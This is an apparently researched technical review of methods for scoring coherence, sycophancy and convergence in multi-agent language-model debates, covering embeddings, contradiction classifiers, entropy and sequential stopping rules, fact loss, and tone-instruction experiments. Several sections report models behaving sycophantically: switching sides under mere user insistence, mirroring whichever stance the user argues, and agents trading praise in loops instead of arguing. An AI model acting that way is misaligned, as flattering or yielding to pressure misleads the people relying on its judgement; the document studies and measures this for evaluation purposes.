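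Newer and larger models still have this problem. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to find arguments for or against a claim, and 39.7% of the arguments it retrieved were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Training on examples of opposing arguments cut this to 2%. On another set of arguments, though, the training raised the share of retrieved arguments that took the requested side on the wrong topic from 5.6% to 12.9%.

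Embeddings are used mainly because they are fast. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that comparing every pair among 1,000 sentences takes about 4.5 minutes with embeddings and 4.5 hours with a classifier that reads both sentences together. A four-turn debate has only six pairs of messages per agent, so evaluators of single debates have little reason to accept the errors embeddings make.

The simplest vectors count words, and they can score opposite stances as more similar than matching ones. "Abolish fares" shares both its words with the four-word sentence "do not abolish fares", so the cosine is 2/(√2 × √4) = 0.71. Many programs first drop very common words such as "do" and "not", which makes the two sentences identical and raises the score to 1. "Abolish fares" and "make buses free" express a similar stance but share no words, so they score 0.

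### 7,500 discussions about labels

One of the measures in Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, is also based on word counts. They simulated 7,500 discussions in which two, three or five models did *inductive coding*, a social-science method of attaching short thematic labels, or codes, to passages of text. The passages were 500 online comments on which human annotators had disagreed. Each model proposed a code, revised it over one to five rounds after reading summaries of the others' messages, then gave a final version.

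Parfenova and colleagues tracked three things for each model:

- *Code stability* is how much of a model's output stays the same from one round to the next. Their methods section counts only outputs that are identical character for character, while their results describe the share of unchanged tokens.
- *Self-consistency* is the cosine between successive outputs. They describe it as semantic, but the vectors are word counts that give less weight to common words.
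- *Lexical confidence* is the number of certainty cues, such as "clearly", minus the number of hedges, such as "might", divided by the length of the message.

Stability stayed high throughout for four of the five models but varied more for DeepSeek. Yet DeepSeek and Mistral had the highest self-consistency. An agent can reuse its vocabulary even when it rewrites its output, and DeepSeek's output included its written reasoning, which may have raised the overlap. Lexical confidence rose over the rounds for every model.

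In one discussion, Mistral began with "Misguided Compassion", and all five models ended with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique". A model could make such a change gradually, with each message very similar to the one before, and still score as self-consistent. Comparing each message with the first as well would reveal the drift.

These measures are nearly useless for A's debate. No two of A's messages are identical, so stability in the strict sense is zero even between turns 1 and 2, where A doesn't change sides. None of the messages contains any of Parfenova and colleagues' example cues, so A's lexical confidence would probably be zero in all four turns.

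### Looking for contradictions

*Natural language inference* is the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. *MoCoRP* (2025) describes how researchers have used it to keep chatbots consistent and have built training sets for this purpose. One of these sets, Dialogue NLI, pairs descriptions of a character with lines of dialogue (*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue*, 2026). A classifier trained on such pairs can recognise that "abolish fares" and "do not abolish fares" contradict each other, despite the words they share.

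If the classifier gives the probability that message *t* contradicts an earlier message *s*, a simple coherence score is one minus the average over all pairs:

coherence = 1 − (2 / (T(T − 1))) Σ_{s<t} P(t contradicts s)

The table shows the verdicts a good classifier should reach on A's messages, next to their word-count similarity.

| Pair of turns | Word-count similarity | Contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
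| 1 and 2 | 0 | no |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | no |
| 1 and 4 | 0.45 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | 0.12 | no |
| 2 and 4 | 0.14 | yes |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | no |

The two contradictory pairs have the highest similarity, because turns 1 and 4 share the words "fares should" and turns 2 and 4 share "I". Two of the six pairs are contradictory, so coherence is 0.67. But an evaluator who compared only successive messages would find no contradictions and give A a perfect score, because the noncommittal turn 3 comes between the old stance and the new one.

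Isolated pairs also leave out what the other speaker said. "You make an excellent point about funding" is impossible to interpret without knowing whether B's point was for or against free buses. In a contradiction-detection test reported in *VISTA* (2025), giving the model the whole dialogue raised F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed contradictions and false alarms, by 9.3 points for GPT-4o and 61.2 for GPT-5. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives an LLM judge the conversation, and the judge lists the speaker's earlier lines that clearly conflict with the current one. For A's turn 4, it should list turns 1 and 2.

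### Asking for an opinion or arguing for one

All these measures compare messages within one conversation. An agent that agrees with its opponent from the start will score well, even if it would have agreed just as readily with someone who argued the opposite.

In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) test for this by varying the other speaker's stance. They wrote 38 claims in Brazilian Portuguese, such as that abortion should be decriminalised, and had a simulated user discuss each one with 13 models for five turns. The user was neutral, agreed with the claim or disagreed with it. In *direct* conversations, the user asked for the model's opinion with growing insistence. In *indirect* ones, the user argued a side, or explored both sides if neutral, without asking for the model's opinion. A judge then labelled the model's last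 reply "agree", "disagree", "neutral" or "refusal".

The three labels for a claim, one per user, place the model in one of nine classes. If the model agrees with the claim in all three conversations, it has a position that doesn't depend on the user. If it agrees when the user agrees and disagrees when the user disagrees, Nogueira and colleagues class it as a sycophant on that claim. The bus-fare transcript gives only the label for an opponent who wants to keep fares. To classify A, an experimenter would also have to run it with someone who argues for free buses and someone who is undecided.

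The median model was a sycophant on 50.0% of the claims in direct conversations and 78.9% in indirect ones. According to the abstract, the indirect rates are two to three times higher. That fits some models, such as Llama 4 Maverick (34.2% and 94.7%), but the medians differ by a factor of about 1.6. The rate fell from 31.6% to 23.7% for Kimi K2 and rose only from 5.3% to 7.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

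The judging rules may account for part of the increase. Models rarely state an opinion in the indirect conversations, so the judge considers whether the model conceded the user's arguments. As in A's turn 3, this is ambiguous, because a model may grant several good points without changing sides. The results for single claims are also noisy. When Nogueira and colleagues ran 148 conversations a second time with the same settings, the final label matched the first run's in 79.1% of them.

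They also labelled every turn in a sample of 289 conversations and found that only 31.5% kept the same label throughout. Movement towards the user's side was more common in direct conversations (51.0%) than in indirect ones (36.3%), although the indirect ones produced more sycophancy overall. In the indirect conversations, which were arguments, the models had often taken the user's side in their first reply, so they had less room to move towards it later. An evaluator who counted only this movement would have judged the models to be more stable in the conversations where they were more sycophantic.

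### Coherence and stubbornness

An agent can get a perfect score on nearly every measure in this section by repeating its first message. Hong and colleagues found that base models, which have not had the extra training that turns them into assistants, tended to repeat the same output from the second turn of a debate to the fifth. The researchers considered turn of flip uninformative for these models and didn't report it.

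The opposite error is to penalise an agent for revising its view in response to valid evidence. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) ran 55 conversations in which the user supplied valid new evidence partway through and the model was supposed to revise its view if the evidence warranted it. They applied Hong and colleagues' judge prompt and counting rules, with the model's first answer as the side to defend, and found flips in 25 conversations. Their own judge accepted 14 of the 25 as correct revisions and failed the other 11 for reasons unrelated to the flip. It also failed 9 of the 30 conversations without a flip, because the model had steadily accommodated the user without changing sides.

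Hong and colleagues use another language model as the judge, and it makes mistakes. They also didn't design their method for ordinary debates. Their scripted user gives no reasons, so a model that flips in their debates can't be responding to a good argument. In an ordinary debate, B does give reasons, and a flip count doesn't distinguish a model that changes its mind after decisive evidence from one that gives in to repetition.

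Under the rules set by Pulipaka and colleagues, a model should keep a supported position when the user merely insists, gets upset or appeals to status, and revise it when new facts or reasoning warrant it. In their example, a team leader suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. A verified message in which the colleague admits this gives the model a reason to agree, but the leader saying "I need you to take my side" does not.

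On this view, an agent can change its stance any number of times and still be coherent, provided it has an adequate reason for each change and withdraws the claims it no longer holds. A stubborn agent keeps its stance whatever the reasons. The two behave identically until someone offers a good argument, so a scorer can't distinguish them in a debate with only weak arguments.

Current models seem to give in to pressure more often than they ignore evidence. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models in conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. The models broke the rule about pressure 33% of the time on average under an ordinary prompt, and never broke the rule about evidence, perhaps because the evidence was too clear to ignore. Nogueira and colleagues found that the quality of the argument matters somewhat. When a model already had a position, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded it to switch sides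 in 71.0% of attempts, and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 still did so in 59.3%.

An evaluator therefore has to read what B said to judge A's concession. In turn 4, A openly withdraws the earlier stance by saying "I concede", so the change isn't an unnoticed contradiction. But in turn 2, A had already called funding a real concern and still favoured abolition. Unless B then said something new about funding, A has given no reason why the same concern should now decide the question against abolition.

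## When has a debate stopped moving?

Every extra round of a debate costs money and may add nothing, so people who run debates want to know when to stop. They often say that a debate has *converged* or reached *saturation*, which may mean that the agents have run out of new arguments, have stopped changing their stances, or all state the same stance (*consensus*). It is clearest to use "saturation" only for arguments or stances that have stopped changing, and to measure the two separately.

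The agents in a debate may stop changing sides, stop making new arguments, or reach consensus, and any of these can happen without the others. Two agents can defend opposite answers for ten rounds and find a new argument each time. In the bus-fare debate, A makes no new point after turn 2 but changes sides only in turn 4. The debate reaches consensus in that turn, but the consensus may not last, because either agent could still bring up traffic or pollution.

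### Stance entropy

When a debate has more than two agents, an evaluator can summarize their stances by how evenly they split. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

where p_i is the share of agents that choose option *i*. It is 0 when all the agents agree and highest when they spread evenly over the options. If five agents split 3–2,

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) = 0.971 bits

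A 4–1 split gives 0.722 bits, and 5–0 gives 0.

The stopping rule in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* compares H after each round with a threshold:

θ = H_max (1 − e^(−kn))

H_max is the entropy of an even spread over all the available options, *n* is the number of agents, and *k* is a constant. The experimenters tried several values of *k* on 100 four-option questions and kept the most accurate one, 0.14. If H is below θ, the debate ends and the most popular answer wins. If H is still too high after five rounds, the program takes the majority answer, or uses the agents' stated confidence if there is no majority.

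For five agents, the factor in brackets is 0.503. The table shows what the rule would then do with different splits.

| Split | Entropy (bits) | Two options (θ = 0.503) | Four options (θ = 1.007) | Ten options (θ = 1.672) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 | stop | stop | stop |
| 4–1 | 0.722 | continue | stop | stop |
| 3–2 | 0.971 | continue | stop | stop |
| 3–1–1 | 1.371 | impossible | continue | stop |
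| 2–2–1 | 1.522 | impossible | continue | stop |
| 2–1–1–1 | 1.922 | impossible | continue | continue |

Under this rule, a 3–2 split would keep a debate going on a yes-or-no question but end it on a question with four options. With ten options, even a 2–2–1 split would end the debate, although two answers are tied for first. A debate can therefore stop without reaching consensus.

The rule does save computation. Under it, seven copies of Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, answered 45.0% of a set of ten-option questions correctly and wrote an average of 3,150 tokens per question. When the debate instead stopped at the first majority, they answered 43.2% correctly and wrote 4,801 tokens.

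The entropy of the agents' answers doesn't show why the minority moved. Suppose five agents debate whether to abolish bus fares and split 3–2, then 4–1, then 5–0. The entropy falls from 0.971 to 0.722 to 0 bits whether the two dissenters read a decisive argument, copied the majority or would have changed their answers anyway. Entropy also doesn't depend on which side the agents are on. If all five switch from "abolish" to "keep" between two rounds, it is 0 in both.

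Chance alone can produce unanimity. Suppose each of the five agents answers "abolish" with a probability of 60% in every round, whatever the others write. They will all agree in a given round with probability 0.6⁵ + 0.4⁵, or 8.8%. A program that stops at the first unanimous round would then report consensus in 1 − 0.912⁵, or 37%, of five-round debates, although no agent influenced another. Real agents' answers are not independent from round to round, so the true figure would differ. An experimenter can estimate it by applying the same stopping rule to a no-peer control.

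### Deadlock and answer-swapping

Some rules detect patterns that suggest further debate is pointless. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with two agents built on different models and stops at once if their independent answers match. Otherwise, the agents debate, and the program checks for two patterns. In *answer exchange*, each agent adopts the other's previous answer, so the pair goes from AB to BA and back to AB. In *persistent deadlock*, each agent keeps repeating its own answer, so the pair stays at AB.

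The program keeps a counter for each pattern. Let e_t be 1 if the agents swapped answers in round *t* and 0 otherwise. The exchange counter is

E_t = (E_{t−1} + 1) · e_t

so it grows by one with every consecutive swap and returns to zero when the pattern breaks. The deadlock counter works in the same way. When either counter reaches 2, the program ends the debate and calls in more agents. Some of them answer from scratch, others review a summary of the debate, and a weighted vote decides.

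The exchange counter detects two agents that keep swapping answers, which entropy would miss because it stays at 1 bit in every round. But the program compares only answers, so it would treat two agents as deadlocked even if they kept finding new arguments for opposite sides. It also misses some repetition. If one agent alternates between A and C while the other stays at B, both counters stay at zero and the debate runs to its maximum length.

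The deadlock rule would probably end the bus-fare debate too early, because two rounds without a change of stance don't guarantee that the next round will be the same. If B always answers "keep" and the experimenter makes A choose an option in turn 3, A would presumably still pick "abolish". The deadlock counter would reach 1 after turn 2 and 2 after turn 3, so the debate would end just before A concedes.

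### Stability across a set of debates

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, measure stability over many debates at once. Seven copies of a model debate a verdict on each question in a dataset, such as which of two answers is better. After every round, the program counts how many of the seven are right on each question. It then fits a curve to these counts, a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions:

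S_t ~ w · BB(7, α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) · BB(7, α₂, β₂)

A Beta-Binomial distribution describes the number of correct verdicts out of seven when the chance of a correct verdict itself varies. With two of them, the curve can have one peak for questions that most agents get right and another for questions that most get wrong. The program compares the curves from successive rounds using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between their cumulative versions:

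D_t = max over ψ of |F_t(ψ) − F_{t−1}(ψ)|

Here F_t(ψ) is the estimated probability that the rate of correct verdicts is at most ψ. The debates stop when D_t has been below 0.05 for two consecutive rounds. They stopped after two to eight rounds, depending on the model and dataset, with accuracy never much more than one percentage point below that of ten full rounds. Requiring two consecutive rounds proved sensible because, in one test, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell below the threshold by round 3, rose above it again and settled only from round 6.

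Someone running a single debate about bus fares can't use the method to decide when to stop, because it needs many questions and an answer key. The overall distribution can also stay the same while individual debates change, if as many groups switch from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

Agents can reach a stable consensus and still be wrong. On one benchmark of difficult comparisons, Hu and colleagues found that most groups were unanimously right or unanimously wrong by round 2. Final accuracy was between 57% and 68%, so a large minority of the groups had settled on the wrong verdict.

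### A sequential test on a judge's score

An LLM judge can also rate how closely the agents' latest positions agree, from 0 to 1. The simplest rule stops the debate when this score passes a fixed value. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) instead accumulates evidence over the rounds with Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which was designed to decide between two hypotheses with as few observations as possible.

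The experimenter first estimates two curves from earlier debates. One, f₀, describes the judge's scores when the agents have not converged, and the other, f₁, describes the scores when they have. After round R, the program adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios:

Λ_R = Σ_{r=1..R} log[f₁(s_r) / f₀(s_r)]

The program records consensus if Λ_R reaches log((1 − β)/α) and no consensus if Λ_R falls to log(β/(1 − α)), where α and β are the acceptable rates of false consensus and missed consensus. Setting both to 5% puts the boundaries at +2.94 and −2.94. If Λ_R reaches neither boundary within eight rounds, the program stops and marks the result as capped.

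In Morandi's worked example, f₀ has a mean of 0.37 and f₁ a mean of 0.67. A first-round score of 0.85 contributes +4.71, which is enough to declare consensus immediately. A score of 0.20 contributes −3.93, which is enough to declare that there is none. By the same formula, a score of 0.60 contributes about 0.89, so the judge would have to give that score four times in a row to reach consensus.

The calculation treats each round as independent evidence, which is doubtful in a debate. If two agents repeat the same messages, the judge will probably repeat its score of 0.60, and the program will count the same information four times. Morandi simulated correlated scores and found that a fairly strong correlation of 0.6 raised error rates from under 2% to about 7%.

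Morandi then tested the rule with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as the debaters and Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. On school arithmetic problems, debates using the rule stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and used about 4 model calls per problem, compared with 15 for a fixed five-round debate. Accuracy was 97.0% with the rule and 99.0% with the fixed debate, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On multiple-choice questions, debates using the rule ran to the eight-round limit 99.5% of the time and used 32 calls, with about the same accuracy as the five-round debate.

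The agents in the multiple-choice debates nearly always agreed, so disagreement doesn't explain why those debates ran long. For this test, Morandi fitted f₀ to debates that ended in a wrong answer and f₁ to debates that ended in a right one. The average consensus scores were 0.95 for wrong answers and 0.93 for right ones, so the score couldn't show whether the agents were correct. Morandi reasonably treats this as a warning that the score is uninformative. The estimates are shaky, though, because each set of curves came from only 40 questions. At about 94% accuracy, we would expect only two or three of the multiple-choice questions to end in a wrong answer.

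On a political question, nobody can sort past debates by whether they reached the right answer. The experimenter would have to calibrate the test on whether the agents agreed, so the test could detect only agreement. Detecting agreement would also require a judge that can distinguish a shared position from a friendly tone.

### More agreement, less evidence

A discussion can lose information as its participants approach consensus. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss with a framework called DELIBTRACE. The researchers used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit on which human readers disagreed and 1,044 questions based on news articles. GPT-5 divided the background to each question into short factual statements and marked those whose omission could change how someone judged the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial stance of yes or no,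 then discussed the question with the others for three rounds. After each round, an LLM judge recorded the facts and stance in each agent's message.

Before the discussion, the agents together stated nearly all the critical facts. By the third round, they had lost between 22% and 72% of those facts, depending on the model, the type of question and who could read whose messages. In the GPT-4.1 discussions, stance entropy fell steadily over the same rounds, so an evaluator who tracked only the stances would have seen growing agreement and missed the lost facts.

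Part of this loss would happen without discussion, since a model may leave out details each time it rewrites an answer. Wan and colleagues therefore ran GPT-4.1 for three rounds with no messages from other agents. On the news questions, it lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% when every agent read all the others' messages, so most of the loss came with the interaction.

These percentages describe the group as a whole. The study also reports larger losses for individual agents, but these are harder to interpret because the measure used, the Jaccard index, also falls when an agent adds facts. The index is the number of facts that appear in both the agent's original set and its latest message, divided by the number that appear in either. If an agent keeps all four of its own facts and adds four from its peers, its score falls from 1 to 4/8, or 0.5, even though it has lost none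 of its facts.

A fact missing from a message may still be present in the model's computation. An agent may leave a fact out because everyone has already read it, and Ni and Zou found that activations can still represent a fact behind an answer the agent has given up. But readers of the final messages won't see that fact. GPT-5 judged that the facts still present anywhere in the group after three rounds would give a misleading picture of the issue in 64.5% of the moral cases and 58.4% of the news cases.

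Agents can lose facts during a debate even when their stances stay different. When Wan and colleagues told agents to be stubborn, stance entropy stayed much higher than without the instruction, but the number of facts the agents retained was only slightly different. Mixing GPT, Gemini and Qwen models slowed the loss of facts but didn't stop it. An evaluator who cares about evidence therefore has to count the retained facts directly.

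### Three rounds and seven

In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) compared debates of different lengths on 362 topics from Change My View, an online forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Both debaters were copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. One played an analyst who relies on evidence, and the other played an ethicist who focuses on values. A third model moderated without pushing for agreement.

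Reza measured agreement as the cosine similarity between embeddings of the debaters' final stances. This similarity averaged 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven. Messages varied most in the first round and less after that. Parfenova and colleagues similarly found that their agents' embeddings varied along fewer dimensions as discussion went on. Reza concludes that the agents naturally seek consensus and that longer debates strengthen this tendency.

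Scores rose by only 0.012 between three and seven rounds, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.08 between debates. This is good evidence that little changed after round 3. There is much less evidence that the agents came to agree. Neither persona was assigned a side, so two copies of the same model may have held the same view from the start. Embeddings also give high similarity scores to opposite opinions on the same topic, as Truong and colleagues showed with sentences about global warming.

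Reza's examples suggest that debates leave most of the similarity scale unused. In a debate on abolishing the US airport security agency, which Reza presents as an ideal case of consensus, similarity rose from 0.715 after the first round to 1.000 at the end. A debate on film critics, which Reza presents as a breakdown, ended at 0.770, higher than the first-round score of the consensus debate. Without scores for agents that firmly hold opposite sides, we cannot tell how much agreement 0.88 represents.

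A second experiment shows that the moderator can change how a debate ends. Reza gave two copies of another model contrarian personas and had them debate 100 topics for five rounds. When the moderator was told to build consensus, the final statements were noticeably more similar than with a neutral moderator. The debaters' average confidence in their own arguments stayed at about 0.78 in both conditions. The moderator may have changed their positions or only prompted them to write about common ground, and similarity scores can't distinguish between the two.

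### Shared styles and polite loops

Longer debates show what agents do after they run out of things to say. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including free college, zoos and the death penalty. One agent supported a proposal and the other opposed it. The agents were either two copies of the same model (*self-play*) or two different models.

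In self-play, the conversations began alike and drifted towards endings typical of each model. Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly commented on the conversation itself, GPT-4o mini exchanged compliments, and Nemotron repeated slogans. Ko and Geiping call these endings *attractors*, after the states a physical system tends to settle into. When they reran some of the debates with different random seeds, the endings were similar. The pattern also appeared when neither agent had a side to defend.

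They also offer a separation score, computed from embeddings, as evidence that the endings are distinct. It divides the average squared distance between a model's final messages and its nearest rival's by the spread of the model's own. All eight models score above 1, but the formula guarantees this because the average squared distance between two groups includes the spread of each. Subtracting this 1 leaves values from 0.50 to 3.08. Four models fall below 1, which means that the rival's final messages are on average closer to the model's centre than its own are. The endings are therefore better described as overlapping tendencies than as distinct.

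An LLM judge rated several qualities of each message from 0 to 1. *Assertiveness* is how hard the speaker presses the other agent to accept a position, and *force* is how firmly the speaker commits to a claim. The judge also estimated how much of each message was social or transitional talk with no argument in it. The table compares the averages for the first three turns with those for turns 18 to 20.

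| Model | Assertiveness | Force | Share without argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 → 0.29 | 0.61 → 0.63 | 0.02 → 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.38 → 0.25 | 0.60 → 0.53 | 0.03 → 0.43 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.38 → 0.24 | 0.57 → 0.43 | 0.02 → 0.51 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.70 → 0.54 | 0.84 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.11 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.65 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.86 | 0.02 → 0.31 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.75 → 0.70 | 0.01 → 0.23 |

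Assertiveness fell in five of the six models, while force fell in four and by less each time. Most of the agents pressed each other less, but their wording stayed almost as firm. Hedging also dropped, from 0.39 to 0.10 on average. Messages of thanks contain little to hedge, so an evaluator who measured conviction by counting hedges would mistake this drop for growing conviction.

Such a loop formed in a debate about school uniforms between Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-4o mini. Gemini praised GPT-4o mini's reply as thoughtful, GPT-4o mini praised Gemini in return, and each kept answering praise with more praise. By the later turns they were exchanging near-identical statements about dedication and inspiration and had almost stopped discussing uniforms.

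Criticism of the loop can become part of it. In a debate about phones in schools, Claude Haiku asked whether the two agents had tested their consensus or were only reinforcing it. Gemini expressed appreciation and called the question a "critical metacognitive insight".

Many stopping rules would count such a loop as a settled opinion. Successive messages use the same words, so a rule based on stable text would end the debate. A judge that rates agreement would probably give a high score every round, and the sequential test would accumulate these scores as evidence of consensus. If the evaluator infers stances from the messages, it could also read praise for the other agent as support for that agent's side, and the stance entropy would then fall to 0.

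Ko and Geiping tracked stances separately from style by asking each agent after every turn to rate six statements about the topic from 1 to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards the middle of the scale whichever side they had started on. Some GPT agents assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it. Grok's messages grew more similar to its partner's, but their stances stayed apart. Someone using only text similarity to detect consensus could have found it in Grok's debates while the two agents still gave opposite ratings.

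A stable rating is weaker evidence of a settled stance once the debate has begun to loop, because two agents that only thank each other have no reason to reconsider. An evaluator can test whether the stance is settled by introducing a new argument and asking for the ratings again.

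## Does agreeing in words go with a changed position?

Two agents can come to use more similar wording and still give opposite answers, as Grok's debates showed. Measuring how often agreement comes with a change of answer requires recording both in every turn, as Qian did with committees of models. Instructions about tone greatly changed how much the agents said they agreed, but the agents rarely changed their answers. But in one situation, an agent's words were a very good guide to whether it had changed its answer.

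### The object of agreement

The stance a speaker expresses by saying "I agree" depends on the message they are answering. *Stance Classification in Rumours as a Sequential Task Exploiting the Tree Structure* (2016) points out that someone who agrees with a user denying a rumour is also denying it. The same words in reply to a post that spreads the rumour would support it. Both readings require that the speaker agrees with the message's main claim.

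One of Qian's questions was whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both started from "completely disagree". Terra, instructed to be adversarial, attacked two of Inkling's reasons: that university is equally important for everyone and that it is a fundamental right. It still labelled its reply "strongly agree" because it endorsed Inkling's conclusion. Inkling labelled its own reply "leaning agree". It accepted both corrections and revised its reasons, but kept its answer.

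Both agents rejected favouring boys throughout, but an evaluator who read these labels as answers to the survey question would conclude that both supported it. If the evaluator counted objections instead, the agents would appear to disagree often, although they never differed on the answer.

### Fifty questions and three tones

Qian took the questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice items from cross-national surveys. Three language models screened out questions about personal experience, and Qian removed those that depend on an unnamed country or government, then drew 50 at random from the remaining 60. There were three kinds of committee: three copies of Terra (*same model*), three different GPT-5.6 models (*same family*), and Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling (*mixed family*). Each committee debated in pairs and as a trio.

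Every agent first answered alone, choosing an option and writing a paragraph to explain its position. In two-agent debates, the agents then alternated replies for four turns in total. In three-agent debates, they followed a fixed schedule of who replied to whom over five turns. On each turn, an agent produced a reply, a label for its agreement with the message it was answering, its current option and a new statement of its position. The program passed on only the reply, so the other agents never saw the labels.

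The program also gave the agent a tone for each turn. A friendly agent had to look for common ground and concede readily when the other side had merit. A hostile agent had to stress-test every position, including its own, and not agree just to be agreeable. A neutral agent got no extra instruction. Qian assigned the tones before any debate began, without regard to what the agents would write, so the instructions caused the differences in agreement between the tones.

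Qian analysed the debates in five layers:

- *Layer A* is the agent's own label: strongly agree, leaning agree, leaning disagree or strongly disagree.
- *Layer B* is the label that a judge from another model family gives to the text of the reply.
- *Layer C* is whether the agent's option or written position has changed since its previous turn.
- *Layer D* is how far the model's answer probabilities have moved.
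- *Layer E* is whether the agent's last answer in a chain of replies differs from its first.

The labels in the first two layers concern the other message's central position. An agent can strongly agree despite minor reservations, and courtesy alone doesn't count as agreement.

### Tone and agreement

With no instruction about tone, the agents strongly agreed with 64.7% to 92.4% of the messages they answered, depending on the committee. The range was 70.7% to 96.3% under friendly instructions and 9.5% to 19.3% under hostile ones. The table shows the labels in the two-agent debates.

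| Committee | Tone | Strongly agree | Leaning agree | Leaning disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | friendly | 92.3% | 2.0% | 5.7% |
| | neutral | 87.3% | 0.3% | 12.3% |
| | hostile | 16.7% | 71.3% | 12.0% |
| Same family | friendly | 81.0% | 6.0% | 13.0% |
| | neutral | 69.7% | 6.7% | 23.7% |
| | hostile | 19.3% | 57.7% | 23.0% |
| Mixed family | friendly | 70.7% | 15.3% | 14.0% |
| | neutral | 66.7% | 12.0% | 21.0% |
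| | hostile | 9.7% | 46.0% | 43.7% |

Hostile instructions mostly led models to qualify their agreement rather than disagree. Copies of Terra leaned towards disagreeing in 12.0% of hostile turns, no more than in neutral ones, and nearly all of their drop in strong agreement was a shift to qualified agreement. The share of disagreement roughly doubled only in the mixed-family debates. Strong disagreement appeared in just 9 of 7,797 replies.

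An agent could change its label without changing how it writes, so Qian had Gemini 3.8 Flash judge a sample of the replies without seeing the labels or tone instructions. The judge chose the agent's own label for 81.8% to 92.2% of the replies. Some of these matches would occur by chance, because both raters use "strongly agree" so often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

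Here p_o is the observed share of matches and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. For pairs of Terra copies, p_o was 0.913 and kappa was 0.81, so chance alone would have produced matches on just over half of the replies. Across all the committees, kappa ranged from 0.71 to 0.85.

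The judge had the most trouble with qualified agreement. It rated 19.1% to 27.7% of the replies labelled "leaning agree" as strong agreement, which suggests that reservations are easy to miss in a courteous text. Some replies were easier to judge because they practically stated their label. Inkling's message about university education includes the words "I therefore lean toward your rejection of the hierarchy", and Qian didn't remove such phrases.

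Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the judge on 44 of 50 replies, and a human reviewer agreed on 43. This is good evidence that the tone instructions affected the replies as well as the labels. But the agent wrote its reply and its label together, so a match between them can't show that either reflects a change of position.

### Switching after an objection

Agents switched options in 4.1% of the sampled two-agent turns in same-model committees, 5.2% in same-family committees and 4.8% in mixed-family ones. Qian reports these rates for all tones combined. But even if every switch had come in a friendly turn, agents would have switched in only about one in six friendly turns, so tone must have affected answers much less than it affected labels.

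Agents ended a chain of replies on the same option they started with in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Terra was the least stable agent, ending on a different option 12.4% of the time in two-agent debates with other GPT-5.6 models. Three-agent debates were longer and exposed each agent to two others, but produced no more change. These figures count an agent that switched and then switched back as unchanged.

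In half to two thirds of the sampled turns, the agent was answering a message that strongly agreed with it, so the low rates don't mean that the agents ignored objections. The next table covers only the turns that followed a "leaning disagree" message. It shows how often the agent switched options, by the agent's own label, with the number of turns in brackets.

| Agent's own label | Same model | Same family | Mixed family |
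|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 100% (16) | 100% (19) | 55.0% (20) |
| Leaning agree | no figure (1) | 53.8% (14) | 17.5% (40) |
| Leaning disagree | 1.9% (60) | 3.1% (103) | 1.8% (116) |

This is the study's best result for text-based scoring. When an agent strongly agreed with an objection to its own view, it nearly always switched in two kinds of committee and about half the time in the third. When it kept disagreeing, it almost never switched. The top row contains under 3% of the sampled turns but, by Qian's percentages, about half of all switches.

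The same label is much weaker evidence of a changed position when an evaluator ignores the previous message. Only about 5% of all sampled turns with strong agreement included a switch, because most of those agents were answering someone who already agreed with them. A program that only counts expressions of agreement would miss this difference, so it also has to check whether the previous message opposed the agent.

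The cells in the top row contain few turns. If the true switch rate were 90%, there would still be a 19% chance of 16 switches in 16 turns (0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.19). Similarly, 11 switches in 20 turns are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Several turns may also come from debates on the same question, which would make the figures even less certain.

Qian's instructions probably strengthened the association too, because they required the agent's option and position to be consistent with the reasoning in its reply. "Strongly agree" means support for the other message's central position. If that position is a different answer to the survey question, an agent that endorses it can hardly keep its old option without contradicting itself. The 100% figures therefore show mainly that the agents were consistent within a single response, and don't establish that an agent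 would give the new answer again if asked separately.

In the mixed-family debates, nine agents strongly agreed with an objection but kept their option. Like Inkling in the university debate, some may have accepted a criticism of their reasons from an agent that had chosen the same option.

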